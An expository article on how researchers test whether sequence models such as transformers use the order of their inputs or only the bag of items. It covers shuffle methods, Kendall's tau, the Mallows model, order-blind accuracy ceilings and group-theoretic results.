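# Testing whether sequence models use order or only a bag of events

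## What it means for a model to use order

"The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same five words but differ in who saved whom. Order also matters in sequences of actions. Someone who copies a file to a backup disk and then deletes the original still has the file, but if they delete it first, there is nothing left to copy.

A sequence model is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an ordered list of items and produces an output, such as the next word, a label, or a move in a game. The model may track how the items follow one another, or it may track only which items occurred and how often. A good score rarely shows which, because in much ordinary data the items alone are enough to predict the answer. Researchers therefore reorder the input without changing its contents and look at what changes in the model's outputs and internal activity.

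### Definitions

A sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a list in which every item has a position. Its multiset, or bag, consists of only the items and their counts. The bag of the lawyer sentence contains "the" twice and "lawyer", "saved" and "author" once each. A permutation π rearranges the positions, and πx is the resulting sequence.

A function f is order-blind if f(x) = f(πx) for every sequence x and every permutation π. It is order-sensitive if the equation fails for at least one reordering. One pair of orderings with different outputs proves order-sensitivity, but matching pairs don't prove order-blindness, because an untested pair could still differ. A model can also be order-sensitive to a degree too small to matter.

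The simplest order-blind function is a sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same code. So would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To distinguish such pairs, a network has to tie each item to its place or role, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

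In these tests, f may stand for the model's final answer or for a representation, the vector of internal activations that the model computes for an input or for one position in it. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector, to find out what a representation contains. For example, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to distinguish the vectors of 864 subject nouns from those of 864 object nouns. A probe is one kind of readout, which is any procedure that turns a representation into a result. A readout can be order-blind even when the representation it uses is not.

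### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a task needs order depends on the task and its data. Given only the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion", most people can guess who did the chopping. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that word order is often redundant in this way, and that it matters only in sentences like "The onion chopped the chef".

Whether a model uses order can differ from whether the task requires it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of one sentence per example in GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, and tested classifiers built on BERT and two related language models. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75% to 90% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers for all six tasks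 were built on the same pretrained networks, so these networks could use order when training on the task rewarded it. Keeping the same prediction is not a mistake if the right answer hasn't changed, but the classifiers also mostly kept their predictions when the researchers swapped two nouns, which often changes a sentence's meaning.

A model can also use order when the task does not depend on it. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question stays the same when the options are reordered, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering them shifted the confidence of three small language models. One remedy is to average each option's probability over many orderings. If the average covers all possible orderings, the result cannot depend on the original order. Averaging raised the accuracy of one model, Phi-2, from 0.63 to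 0.93 on one set of science questions and lowered it from 0.55 to 0.45 on another.

A model's representations may encode order even when the answer doesn't depend on it. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 language models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for G(F(3)). The answer is −2 in any order. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orderings, and Tao measured the distance between the average representations of different orderings, relative to the spread of problems within one ordering. More accurate models separated the orderings more, with rank correlations between accuracy and separation of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size, and the separation may reflect superficial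 layout. Still, the result shows that models can give correct, order-independent answers while their representations depend on order.

A readout can also lose information that a representation contains. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a proposed method for monitoring language models that translates part of their activations into a list of active concepts. Probes on the full activations at the end of a sentence identified who acted on whom with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Probes on the part that the method translates reached only 57% to 59%, slightly worse than probes on a random slice of the same size. However, probes trained on some pairs of nouns and tested on another fell below chance, even on the full activations, so the high accuracies are not evidence of a general code for roles. Role is also different from order. The test sentences mixed active,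 passive and other constructions, and word order determines roles only in combination with grammar.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that, in four older language models, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to the vector for the reversed sentence than to the one for its passive paraphrase, "The author was saved by the lawyer". Human raters judged the paraphrase more similar. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden activations mostly stayed below 60% accuracy at telling matching roles from reversed ones, but the attention weights of a single component in BERT gave 79%. Whether experimenters find this information therefore depends a good deal on which part of the model they examine.

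### How order enters a model

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps a running state, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Order can affect the result because each item acts on a state that earlier items have changed. McCoy and colleagues trained ten such networks to reverse lists of letters, with a single vector as the only link between the half that reads the list and the half that writes it out. All ten reached 100% accuracy on new lists, so that vector had to encode both the letters and their positions. But recurrence alone does not guarantee that the state preserves order. If g only adds, so that hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + φ(xₜ) for some function φ of the current item, the final state is a sum that does not depend on the order of the items. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, notes that a layer of a linear transformer, a simplified design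 often described as recurrent, updates its memory in this additive way.

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has no running state. Its central operation is self-attention. Each token (a word or piece of a word) produces three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, and the output at position i is a weighted sum of values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

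If the tokens carry no information about their positions, each attention weight depends only on what the tokens are, and the weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. Rearranging the input therefore rearranges the outputs in the same way without changing their values. If the tokens are the rows of a matrix X and P is a permutation matrix, then SelfAttention(PX) = P·SelfAttention(X). *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this in a few lines. Queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, so the weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ, and the output is PAPᵀPV = PAV, since PᵀP is the identity. This property is called equivariance, while invariance means that the result does not change at all, though some authors use "invariance" for both. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result by induction to any number of layers.

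Such a network treats its input as a bag, meaning a set that allows repeats. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of "123+456=" and "321+546=". Both contain the same characters and end with the equals sign, so the network must make the same prediction for what comes next, although the sums are 579 and 867.

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes two common ways to recover order. One is to add position encodings. For each position i, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, adds a learned vector pᵢ to the token's vector eᵢ, so the first layer receives eᵢ + pᵢ (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026). Attention still operates on a set, but the set now contains word-and-place pairs, which completely determine the sequence. Other schemes encode the offset between two tokens instead of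 absolute positions.

The other way is the causal mask, which keeps later tokens from influencing earlier ones in models that generate text from left to right. It restricts the sum at position i to positions j ≤ i. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Transformer Dissection* that masked attention is not equivariant. But with only one masked layer and no position encodings, the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it. If those tokens are reordered and the last token stays last, its query is unchanged and its output is a weighted sum over the same bag.

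A second layer can distinguish orders that a single layer cannot. Irie compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). For example, suppose a, b and c have the values 1, 3 and 5, and every token gives equal weight to itself and all tokens before it. The first layer turns (1, 3, 5) into the running averages (1, 2, 3), and (3, 1, 5) into (3, 2, 3). The last entry is 3 in both cases, but the first entries differ because the first token has no earlier tokens to average with. The second layer averages these entries again, so the last position becomes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 in one case and (3 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67 in the other.

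Trained models use this possibility. Zuo and Guerzhoy trained a six-layer masked transformer on three-digit addition and got 99.6% accuracy without position encodings and 100% with them. Removing the position encodings from such a model therefore does not make it order-blind. *Set-LLM* (2025) is designed to ignore the order of chosen parts of its input, which requires changing both the encodings and the mask.

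### What averaging over positions loses

Many studies use mean pooling, which reduces a sequence to one vector by averaging the vectors at all its positions. The average does not record where each vector was, so it preserves information about order only to the extent that the individual vectors already contain it. If each word has one fixed vector, the average contains no information about order. Adding a position vector pᵢ to each word vector eᵢ, as GPT-2 does, does not help if the sums are averaged directly, because the result is the average word vector plus the average position vector, and neither changes when the words are reordered.

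After attention has mixed the tokens, their vectors may depend on order, and then their average can too. In the example above, the first-layer outputs average to 2 for (a, b, c) and to about 2.67 for (b, a, c). Averaging can also hide order, because outputs of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) would have the same average. If the pooled vector differs between orderings, it carries order information, but the vectors at individual positions may carry that information even when the pooled vector doesn't change. Tao pooled in this way, so the separation between rule orderings in that study had to come from information about the surrounding tokens in each token's vector.

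### The basic test

The test has four steps: choose a reordering, hold the contents fixed, compare, and interpret. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) gives a clean example, using transformers trained on sequences of elements from mathematical groups where the order of multiplication matters. For 2,048 sequences per trained model, the paper randomly reorders everything up to a given position and compares the model's output distributions before and after. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

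The meaning of a drop in score depends on how the sentence was reordered. A full shuffle destroys the sentence's grammar and familiar phrases as well as the order of its nouns, whereas exchanging two nouns keeps the grammar intact. A random shuffle can also return the original sentence, so Pham and colleagues reshuffled until the sentence changed.

Keeping the contents fixed while changing the order takes care. Moving a word can change its capitalization or how it is split into tokens, which changes the bag. If the last word changes, a model that predicts from the final position may react only to that change. The new order may also change the correct answer, so experimenters have to check whether it does.

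Comparing only final answers can miss changes in the probabilities behind them. The choice of examples also affects what a test can detect. Pham and colleagues kept only examples that the classifier had got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. This works for measuring how many correct answers survive a shuffle, but it leaves out any wrong answers that the shuffle would have corrected.

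Most disputes are about interpretation. A model may fail on a shuffled input because it relied on order or because the input was unlike its training data, and it may succeed because it ignores order or because the task never needed it. The group experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because its elements were drawn independently and uniformly, so a reordered sequence was exactly as likely as the original. Past a certain point in the sequence, which differed by model, the average divergence was only 0.0012 to 0.0163 bits, while reorderings before that point did change the output. Those late predictions were close to order-blind, though the paper does not describe them as strictly order-blind.

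## Ways to reorder a sequence and what each one keeps fixed

A full shuffle destroys grammar, phrases and all other order at once, so a drop in score doesn't show which change caused it. Gentler reorderings keep some of this structure, and comparing their effects on the score can narrow down what kind of order a model uses.

Researchers can reorder the input of a model trained on ordinary data to see what it relies on, or train new models on reordered data to see which orders a model can learn. The two approaches can give quite different results. A model trained on ordinary English may fail on backward sentences, while a model trained on backward English may predict it about as well as another model predicts forward English. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, took the second approach and trained small GPT-2 models on differently reordered versions of the same English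 text. Several of the examples below come from that paper.

### Full shuffles

A full shuffle makes every ordering equally likely. *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual procedure, in which a program swaps the last element with one picked at random from the whole sequence, then repeats this for the part before it. This keeps the bag fixed, along with any quantity that depends only on the bag, but usually breaks up adjacent pairs. If all n elements are different, each of the n − 1 original adjacent pairs has a 1/n chance of staying adjacent in the same order, so on average fewer than one pair survives.

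More survives than one might expect when each word has one fixed vector. Suppose eₜ is the vector of the word at position t, ē is the average vector and M is the number of words. The covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around their average, is

Σ = (1/M) Σₜ (eₜ − ē)(eₜ − ē)ᵀ

A shuffle only rearranges the terms of this sum. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, conclude that shuffling changes only the timing and preserves the average, the covariance, the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) and the distribution of values along each direction.

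To measure timing, they marked the words with the highest 5% of values along a direction and calculated how irregular the gaps between them were. In 28 literary and scientific texts, the gaps along each of the first 20 directions were more irregular in the original than in its shuffled versions. The shuffle changed only the order, so the difference had to come from order. A generic kind of order could still have explained it, such as a tendency for rare words to follow rare words over long stretches. To test this, they also reordered each text in a way that reproduced the long-range correlations in word frequency, and the resulting gaps were no more irregular than those of a full shuffle.

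### Blocks, windows and reversal

A block shuffle cuts the sequence into runs of neighbouring elements, called n-grams, and rearranges the runs. Pham and colleagues did this with runs of one, two and three words. With three-word runs, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?", which keeps five of the seven neighbouring word pairs. In a task of recognising duplicate questions, 83% of the classifiers' correct predictions stayed correct when single words were shuffled, compared with 88% for two-word runs and 89% for three-word runs. Some of the damage from a full shuffle therefore seems to come from broken phrases. In the grammaticality task, however, longer runs hardly helped. Accuracy was still only 54% with two-word runs and 56% with three-word runs, so those classifiers also responded to how the phrases fitted together.

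A window shuffle cuts the sequence into windows of fixed size and reorders items only within each window, so the coarse order stays fixed. GPT-2 splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, with "bookshelf" broken into "books", "he" and "lf". With windows of three, Kallini and colleagues' shuffle gives "his He cleans", then "books very messy", then the full stop followed by "he lf". No token moves more than two places. If a model's output holds up under a window shuffle but not under a block shuffle, the model depends more on the rough position of items than on their exact order. Kallini and colleagues used windows of three, five and ten tokens to increase the disruption in steps.

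Their even-odd shuffle is less local. It takes every second token, starting with the first, then appends the rest. Adjacent tokens end up about half a sentence apart, and tokens that were two places apart become adjacent. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) formally defines this shuffle and window shuffles, and measures their effect with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about an element given only the m − 1 elements before it. It estimates this entropy with a simple model of short strings. A reversible shuffle can raise this local uncertainty substantially without removing any information from the sentence as a whole.

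Reversal keeps the distance between every two elements but swaps which comes first. Reversing the input of a trained model tests whether the model relies on direction as well as closeness. Training on reversed sequences tests whether one direction is easier to learn. We might expect little difference, since the total uncertainty of a text is the same in both directions and an ideal predictor would do equally well on both. Still, Kallini and colleagues point out that reversal disrupts links such as the one between a pronoun and an earlier noun.

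*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these shuffles on larger models and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Full reversal raised perplexity by 1.1% for GPT-2 and lowered it by 0.5% for two Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The Llama models had already learned ordinary English before they trained on the reversed text, so their result shows that they could adapt to it but leaves open whether they would learn it equally well from scratch.

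### Exchanging elements

The most targeted operation swaps two chosen elements and leaves the rest in place. Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns in the smoking question to get "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?". Every noun position still holds a noun. This tests whether a model registers which element fills which role. In the grammaticality task, accuracy was 72% after noun swaps and near chance after full shuffles.

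The same idea applies to whole sequences if elements may move only within their category. *Cross-Linguistic Distinctive-Feature Constraints on Segmental Triphones* (2026), a study of which speech sounds follow one another, compares two shuffles within words. The first moves sounds freely, while the second moves consonants only to consonant positions and vowels only to vowel positions, so it could turn "melon" into "lonem" but not "mlneo". If a pattern disappears under the free shuffle but survives the restricted one, it can be explained by the alternation of consonants and vowels alone. The study repeats each kind of shuffle with 20 random seeds per language because any single shuffle may be unusual.

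### One fixed permutation for each length

Kallini and colleagues also drew one random permutation for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. The reordered sentences look fully shuffled, but anyone who knows the permutation can restore them, whereas shuffling each sentence separately leaves only a bag of words.

The difference between a random shuffle and a fixed permutation matters most when a model trains on the reordered text. A 20-word sentence without repeated words has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so choosing one at random can add up to 61 bits of randomness that no model could predict. Prediction then gets worse even for a model that has learned everything there is to learn. A fixed permutation adds almost no randomness, so it tests whether a model can learn an arbitrary but regular order. In Kallini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 predicted text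 with fixed permutations better than randomly shuffled text, but worse than ordinary English.

Jia and colleagues found that the gap between the effects of the two shuffles widened with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, which they also trained further rather than from scratch, fixed permutations raised perplexity by 22% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 17% in the 14-billion-parameter model. With random shuffles, the increase grew from 34% to 39%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the loss of meaning in randomly shuffled sentences. At least part of it has a simpler explanation, which is that a better model can reduce every kind of error except that caused by random choices.

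When a trained model is tested on reordered input without being retrained, it makes little difference whether the reordering rule is consistent, because the model has no chance to learn it.

### Measuring disruption with Kendall's tau

Comparing these operations calls for a common measure of how far an ordering is from the original. Kendall's tau, introduced by the statistician Maurice Kendall in 1938, looks at every pair of elements. Let C be the number of pairs that keep their original order and D the number that do not. The Kendall distance d is simply D, which is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that restores the original. The coefficient τ puts this on a fixed scale:

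τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

τ is 1 for the original order and −1 for a full reversal, and it averages 0 over random shuffles. For example, turning "the robot paints the cat" into "robot the paints cat the" puts two of the ten pairs out of order, so d = 2 and τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The noun exchange in the smoking question puts seven of 28 pairs out of order, so τ = 0.5. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) uses τ to grade reordered premises in logic problems, dividing the scale into ten bands of width 0.2 and testing language models on each.

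However, τ alone doesn't show what a reordering keeps fixed. Moving the last of four elements to the front gives τ = 0, the value often described as random order, although the other three elements are still in sequence. Reversal gives the lowest possible τ, but all adjacent elements stay adjacent. Two reorderings with the same τ can therefore affect a model very differently.

### The Mallows model

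The operations so far come in separate kinds and sizes. The Mallows model, published by Colin Mallows in 1957, offers a continuous dial between intact and random order. It gives each permutation π the probability

P(π) = exp(−θ·d(π, π₀)) / Z(θ)

where π₀ is the original order, d is usually the Kendall distance, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional swap of neighbours multiplies the probability by e^(−θ). When θ is large, nearly all the probability is on the original order. Smaller positive values give local scrambling, and at θ = 0 every order is equally likely. Negative values favour orders close to full reversal.

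With three elements and θ = 1, the original order has a probability of 0.49. The two orders one swap away have 0.18 each, the two orders at distance two have 0.07 each, and the reversal has 0.02.

Drawing such permutations is easy. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that builds the new order by inserting the original elements one at a time. Placing an element at the end of the list so far has a relative weight of 1, and each place further to the left multiplies this by e^(−θ), because the element passes one more predecessor. The same study gives the normalising constant:

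Z(θ) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 − e^(−iθ)) / (1 − e^(−θ))

The same θ disrupts longer sentences less, relative to the maximum possible number of swaps. At θ = 1, a five-word sentence is on average 1.7 swaps from its original order, out of a possible 10 (17%). A 20-word sentence is on average about 10.5 swaps away, out of a possible 190 (about 6%).

Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, used this dial to study why some languages tolerate free word order better than others. In Czech, "Robot maluje kočku" (the robot paints the cat) keeps its core meaning in all six word orders because the ending of "kočku" marks it as the object. The English word "cat" has no such ending. If models learned scrambled text more easily in free-order languages, that would suggest that such endings make up for the missing order.

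They took speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages, five usually classed as having fixed word order and five as having free order. For each language and each of 28 values of θ between −9 and 9, they drew one permutation per sentence length and applied it to all sentences of that length. They then trained small transformers of about 50 million parameters from scratch, with five random seeds per setting, for a total of 1,400 models. They measured surprisal, the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the next token.

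In every language, surprisal rose as the order became less regular and peaked around θ = 0. Reversing the order mattered much less than making it irregular. Surprisal at matching positive and negative values of θ typically differed by about 6% of the increase caused by fully irregular order, and was slightly lower on the reversed side.

The free-order languages were no more robust as a group (p = 0.55). Statistics of the vocabulary, such as how much of the text the 100 most frequent words cover, predicted the differences between languages better. A regression on these statistics, trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth, explained 97% of the variance in surprisal. That figure is inflated because all ten curves have a similar shape, and a regression on characters per token alone reached 85%. When Mayer Martins and colleagues compared languages separately at each value of θ, the vocabulary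 statistics explained 79% on average, and the division into free and fixed order explained 65%. The comparison covers only ten languages, all European, so it is decent evidence of an association but not of a cause.

The unit of shuffling also matters. Many earlier studies shuffled tokens, which can scatter the pieces of a word, such as the "ma" and "luje" of "maluje". In this experiment, shuffling tokens raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, where words tend to split into more pieces. Comparing languages using shuffled tokens would therefore mix the effects of word order with those of word structure.

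### Shuffles that preserve neighbouring pairs

To test whether a model uses any order beyond which elements are adjacent, researchers can shuffle a sequence while keeping the count of each pair of neighbouring elements exactly the same. Biologists needed such shuffles early because the stability of a folded RNA molecule depends on stacks of adjacent base pairs. A difference between a natural sequence and fully shuffled ones could therefore come entirely from which letters are adjacent.

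In 1985, Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published a way to reorder a sequence while keeping its adjacent pairs. They treated each distinct element as a node in a graph and each adjacent pair as an arrow from its first element to its second, with repeated pairs drawn as repeated arrows. The original sequence is then an Eulerian path, which is a path that uses every arrow exactly once. Any other Eulerian path with the same start and end gives a sequence with the same elements and the same pairs.

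The sequence A B A C A contains the adjacent pairs AB, BA, AC and CA. If each pair is drawn as an arrow, two arrows leave A, one to B and one to C, and one arrow returns from each. The original path visits B first. Visiting C first gives A C A B A, which has the same four pairs. Of the 20 distinct orderings a full shuffle can produce, only these two keep the pairs and the bag of events. The start and end must stay fixed because a path starting at B would give B A C A B, which has the same pairs but a different bag.

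On a larger graph, a random walk may reach the end with some arrows still unused. To prevent this, the algorithm first chooses the last arrow the path will take out of each node except the final one. Following these last exits from any node must lead to the end. The algorithm then shuffles the other exits at each node and follows them in that order. If it draws the set of last exits uniformly at random, every valid sequence is equally likely. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that does this for runs of any length k, using strings of k − 1 elements as nodes. Generating sequences from the observed pair frequencies is simpler but preserves the counts only on average. Repeatedly swapping matching segments is also simpler but may take many steps to produce a properly random sequence.

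The method needs repetition, because a sentence in which every word occurs once has only one path and cannot change. DNA sequences are long and use only four letters, so they can be reordered in far more ways. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, reordered sequences while keeping the exact counts of all six-letter strings, and tested three DNA models on 57 classification datasets. They trained probes on the models' representations and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

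Shuffling lowered the average score of probes trained on the original sequences by 0.143 for the model NTv3, 0.063 for HyenaDNA and 0.024 for DNABERT-2. Part of this drop may have occurred because the shuffled sequences produced representations unlike those the probes were trained on. When Civale and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled sequences, the drops shrank to 0.079, 0.030 and 0.013. These remaining drops are better evidence that the original representations contained useful information about order beyond six-letter strings. The test does not show whether that information concerns absolute positions or the arrangement of particular patterns.

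Sensitivity to order also doesn't guarantee that a representation is useful. Reordering the sequence changed HyenaDNA's representations in ways that affected the probes, but adding these representations to plain six-letter counts lowered a classifier's average score by 0.016, while adding NTv3's raised it by 0.072.

### When order survives the shuffle

Shuffling a sequence doesn't test whether a model uses order if the elements still reveal their original positions. Event records often include timestamps, which a model can in principle use to put shuffled events back in order. It can use ages, such as "12 seconds ago", in the same way.

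Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence*, dealt with this in data on internet routing, in which networks exchange information about available paths. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision tree classifiers to predict whether a route would change within the next 30 seconds. The input included up to five recent updates from another observation point, each with its type, age and a code for its path.

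Liu and colleagues first shuffled the five updates with the ages attached. Log loss (a penalty for poor probability estimates) was lower with the original order than with the shuffled order, by 2.1% for logistic regression and 2.3% for the trees. But the ages still gave the full chronology in the shuffled input, so the gain shows only that the classifiers were sensitive to which update occupied which input slot. They therefore removed the ages from both versions and repeated the comparison. Chronological order still gave lower log loss than shuffled order, by 2.58% for logistic regression and 1.20% for the trees.

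Random placement can also make this comparison unfair, because a classifier with separate slots has to learn the same fact about an update once for every slot. In a third version, the updates were therefore sorted by type and path code, ignoring time. Sorting always gives the same result for the same bag, so predictions based on the sorted list can't depend on the original order of those updates. Compared with this version, chronological order gained only 0.96% for logistic regression and was 0.32% worse for the trees, with a 95% interval from −0.99% to 0.37%. Sorting removed about 63% of the apparent advantage of chronology for logistic regression and left no clear advantage for the trees. The data cover one day of routing, but in general a sorted version of the same contents can be a fairer control than a random one.

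Shuffled text can contain its own clues to the original order. A capital letter can mark the first word and a full stop the end, so Mayer Martins and colleagues converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation before shuffling. Fragments such as "books", "he" and "lf" only make sense together as "bookshelf", and sentence length can also provide information about order.

The words themselves may be enough to recover much of the order, because a bag of words often has few plausible arrangements. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2 could predict the next word when the order of the preceding words had to be inferred, and found that its predictions became only a little worse. A model that performs well after a full shuffle may therefore have ignored the order or partly reconstructed it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

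### The operations compared

The last column assumes that the reordering leaves the correct answer unchanged and that nothing attached to the elements gives their order away.

| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a null result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | The bag | Nearly all adjacent pairs, distances and direction | The bag is enough for this task, or the model reconstructed the order |
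| Block shuffle | The bag and the order inside each block | The order of the blocks | Short phrases are enough |
| Window shuffle | The bag and each element's approximate position | Exact order within each window | Coarse order is enough |
| Reversal | The bag and all distances between elements | Direction | Closeness matters more than direction, or neither matters |
| Exchange of two elements | The bag and all other positions | Which of the two elements stands where | The model doesn't use the roles of these two elements |
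| Shuffle within categories | The bag and the pattern of categories | Which member of a category stands where | The pattern of categories is enough |
| One fixed permutation per length, used in training | The bag and a consistent rule for restoring the order | Natural neighbourhoods and phrases | The model learns an arbitrary regular order as easily as the natural one |
| Mallows shuffle | The bag and as much of the order as θ allows | More of the order as θ approaches 0 | Disruption of this size is too small to matter |
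| Pair-preserving shuffle | The bag, all adjacent-pair counts and both endpoints | Longer patterns and the positions of pairs | Adjacent pairs are enough, or the sequence allowed too little change |

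## How well a model could do without order

Suppose a model scores 90% on sentences in their original order and 60% on shuffled ones. The difference, called the order gap, is 30 points. If a predictor that saw only the bag of words could also reach 90%, order isn't needed for that score, and the model merely does badly when the usual order is missing. If no such predictor could get past 60%, the model gains 30 points from order. The gap is the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing how well a predictor could do from the bag alone.

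The best score that any order-blind predictor could reach is the order-blind ceiling. Given a bag M, such a predictor can do no better than choose the answer y that is most often correct for sequences with that bag. Its accuracy on the bag is the probability of that answer, and the ceiling is the average over bags, weighted by how often each one occurs:

C = E_M [ max_y P(y | M) ]

Suppose a test asks who did what to whom. Half of its sentences contain "chef", "chopped" and "onion", and the chef always does the chopping. The other half contain "lawyer", "saved" and "author", and the lawyer does the saving in 70% of them. An order-blind predictor can get 100% on the first half and 70% on the second, so its ceiling is 85%. A model that scores 92% must have used order, if the test is large enough to rule out luck. This method doesn't shuffle the input, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar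 inputs. A score of 85% or lower doesn't show whether the model used order, because a model can use order and still make many mistakes.

The ceiling depends on the data as well as the question. If the lawyer did the saving in 95% of the sentences, the ceiling would rise to 97.5%. To calculate it, we need to know P(y | M), which usually means we have to design the task ourselves.

### A task with a known ceiling

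*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, by Zhiyu Zhang and Yupeng Li, uses a task of this sort. The inputs are elements of a group, here a set of reversible transformations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the set. For example, the six ways to rearrange three objects form a group. One leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two rotate all three. A network reads a sequence of elements x₁, x₂, … and, after each one, must output the running product x₁x₂…xₜ, the single transformation that has the same effect as all the elements so far.

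Swapping the first two places in the row ABC gives BAC, then swapping the last two gives BCA, and then swapping the outer two gives ACB. The overall effect is to swap the last two places, which is what the middle step does. In all six orders of the three swaps, the overall effect is the same as that of the middle swap. Someone who sees only the bag of swaps doesn't know which one was in the middle, so the best guess at the result is right one time in three.

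The bag does determine parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An odd number of swaps can't restore the row or rotate it, so the product must be one of the three swaps.

Some bags provide more information about the result. For example, three copies of the same swap always produce that swap. If each element is equally likely at every step, a model that ignores order can reach at most 63.4% accuracy for three steps, well above one third. This ceiling falls to 38.5% for eight steps and 33.5% for 17.

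### What the bag reveals about a product

The general result uses commutators. The commutator of x and y is xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, or doing x, doing y, undoing x and undoing y. It is the factor by which the two orders differ, since xy = (xyx⁻¹y⁻¹)yx, and it has no effect if the order of x and y doesn't matter. The commutators and all their products form the commutator subgroup K, and f is the number of elements in K. Two elements belong to the same coset of K if they differ only by a factor from K. For three objects, K contains the two rotations and the transformation that does nothing, so f = 3. Its two cosets are the three even and the three odd rearrangements.

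Zhang and Li proved that, for sequences of three or more elements, an order-blind model can recover a property of the product on every sequence if and only if the property is constant on each coset of K. Parity meets this condition, but the exact rearrangement does not.

One half of the proof is short. Reordering a sequence multiplies its product by something in K, so the coset stays the same and the bag determines it. For the other half, take a sequence that starts with x, y, z and then does nothing. An order-blind model has to give the same answer if y and z trade places, although

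xyz = (xzy)(y⁻¹z⁻¹yz)

and the last bracket is a commutator. Because x can be any element, the answer has to stay the same whenever any product is multiplied by any commutator, and therefore throughout the coset. With only two elements there is no free x, and the bag can reveal slightly more. Two different swaps of three objects always give a rotation, while two identical swaps restore the row, so the bag separates these cases although both are even.

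A second theorem covers guessing the exact product. The bag narrows it down to one coset with f members, so the best guess is right at least 1/f of the time. If the group is finite and the inputs are independent and uniform over the whole group, the ceiling never rises as the sequence gets longer, and it converges to 1/f:

0 ≤ Cₜ − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3) / 2ᵗ⁺¹)

From the 17th position on, this puts the ceiling less than 0.9 percentage points above 1/f for every finite group. The rough reason is that a long bag has so many orderings that their products spread almost evenly over the coset.

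The limit of 1/f depends on which inputs are allowed. If the only input is the transformation that does nothing, the product is always the same, so a model can reach 100% accuracy at any length without using order. The limit also isn't guaranteed when inputs come from a small selection of the group's elements.

### Transformers that stop at the ceiling

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million parameters on sequences of 100 elements and measured accuracy at positions 17 to 100. One of the groups, A₄, consists of the 12 even rearrangements of four objects. Its commutator subgroup has four elements, so A₄ splits into three cosets of four elements each. A transformer trained on A₄ picked the right coset 99.96% of the time and the exact element 24.98% of the time. It spread its probability almost evenly over the four members of the coset.

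The same architecture, with the same amount of training, reached 99.26% exact accuracy on C₈, the rotations of a wheel by eighths of a turn, where order makes no difference. So a general inability to combine a hundred inputs doesn't explain the failure on A₄. The number of cosets doesn't explain it either. SL(2,3), a group with 24 elements, also has three cosets, but each has eight members, and accuracy on that group was about one in eight.

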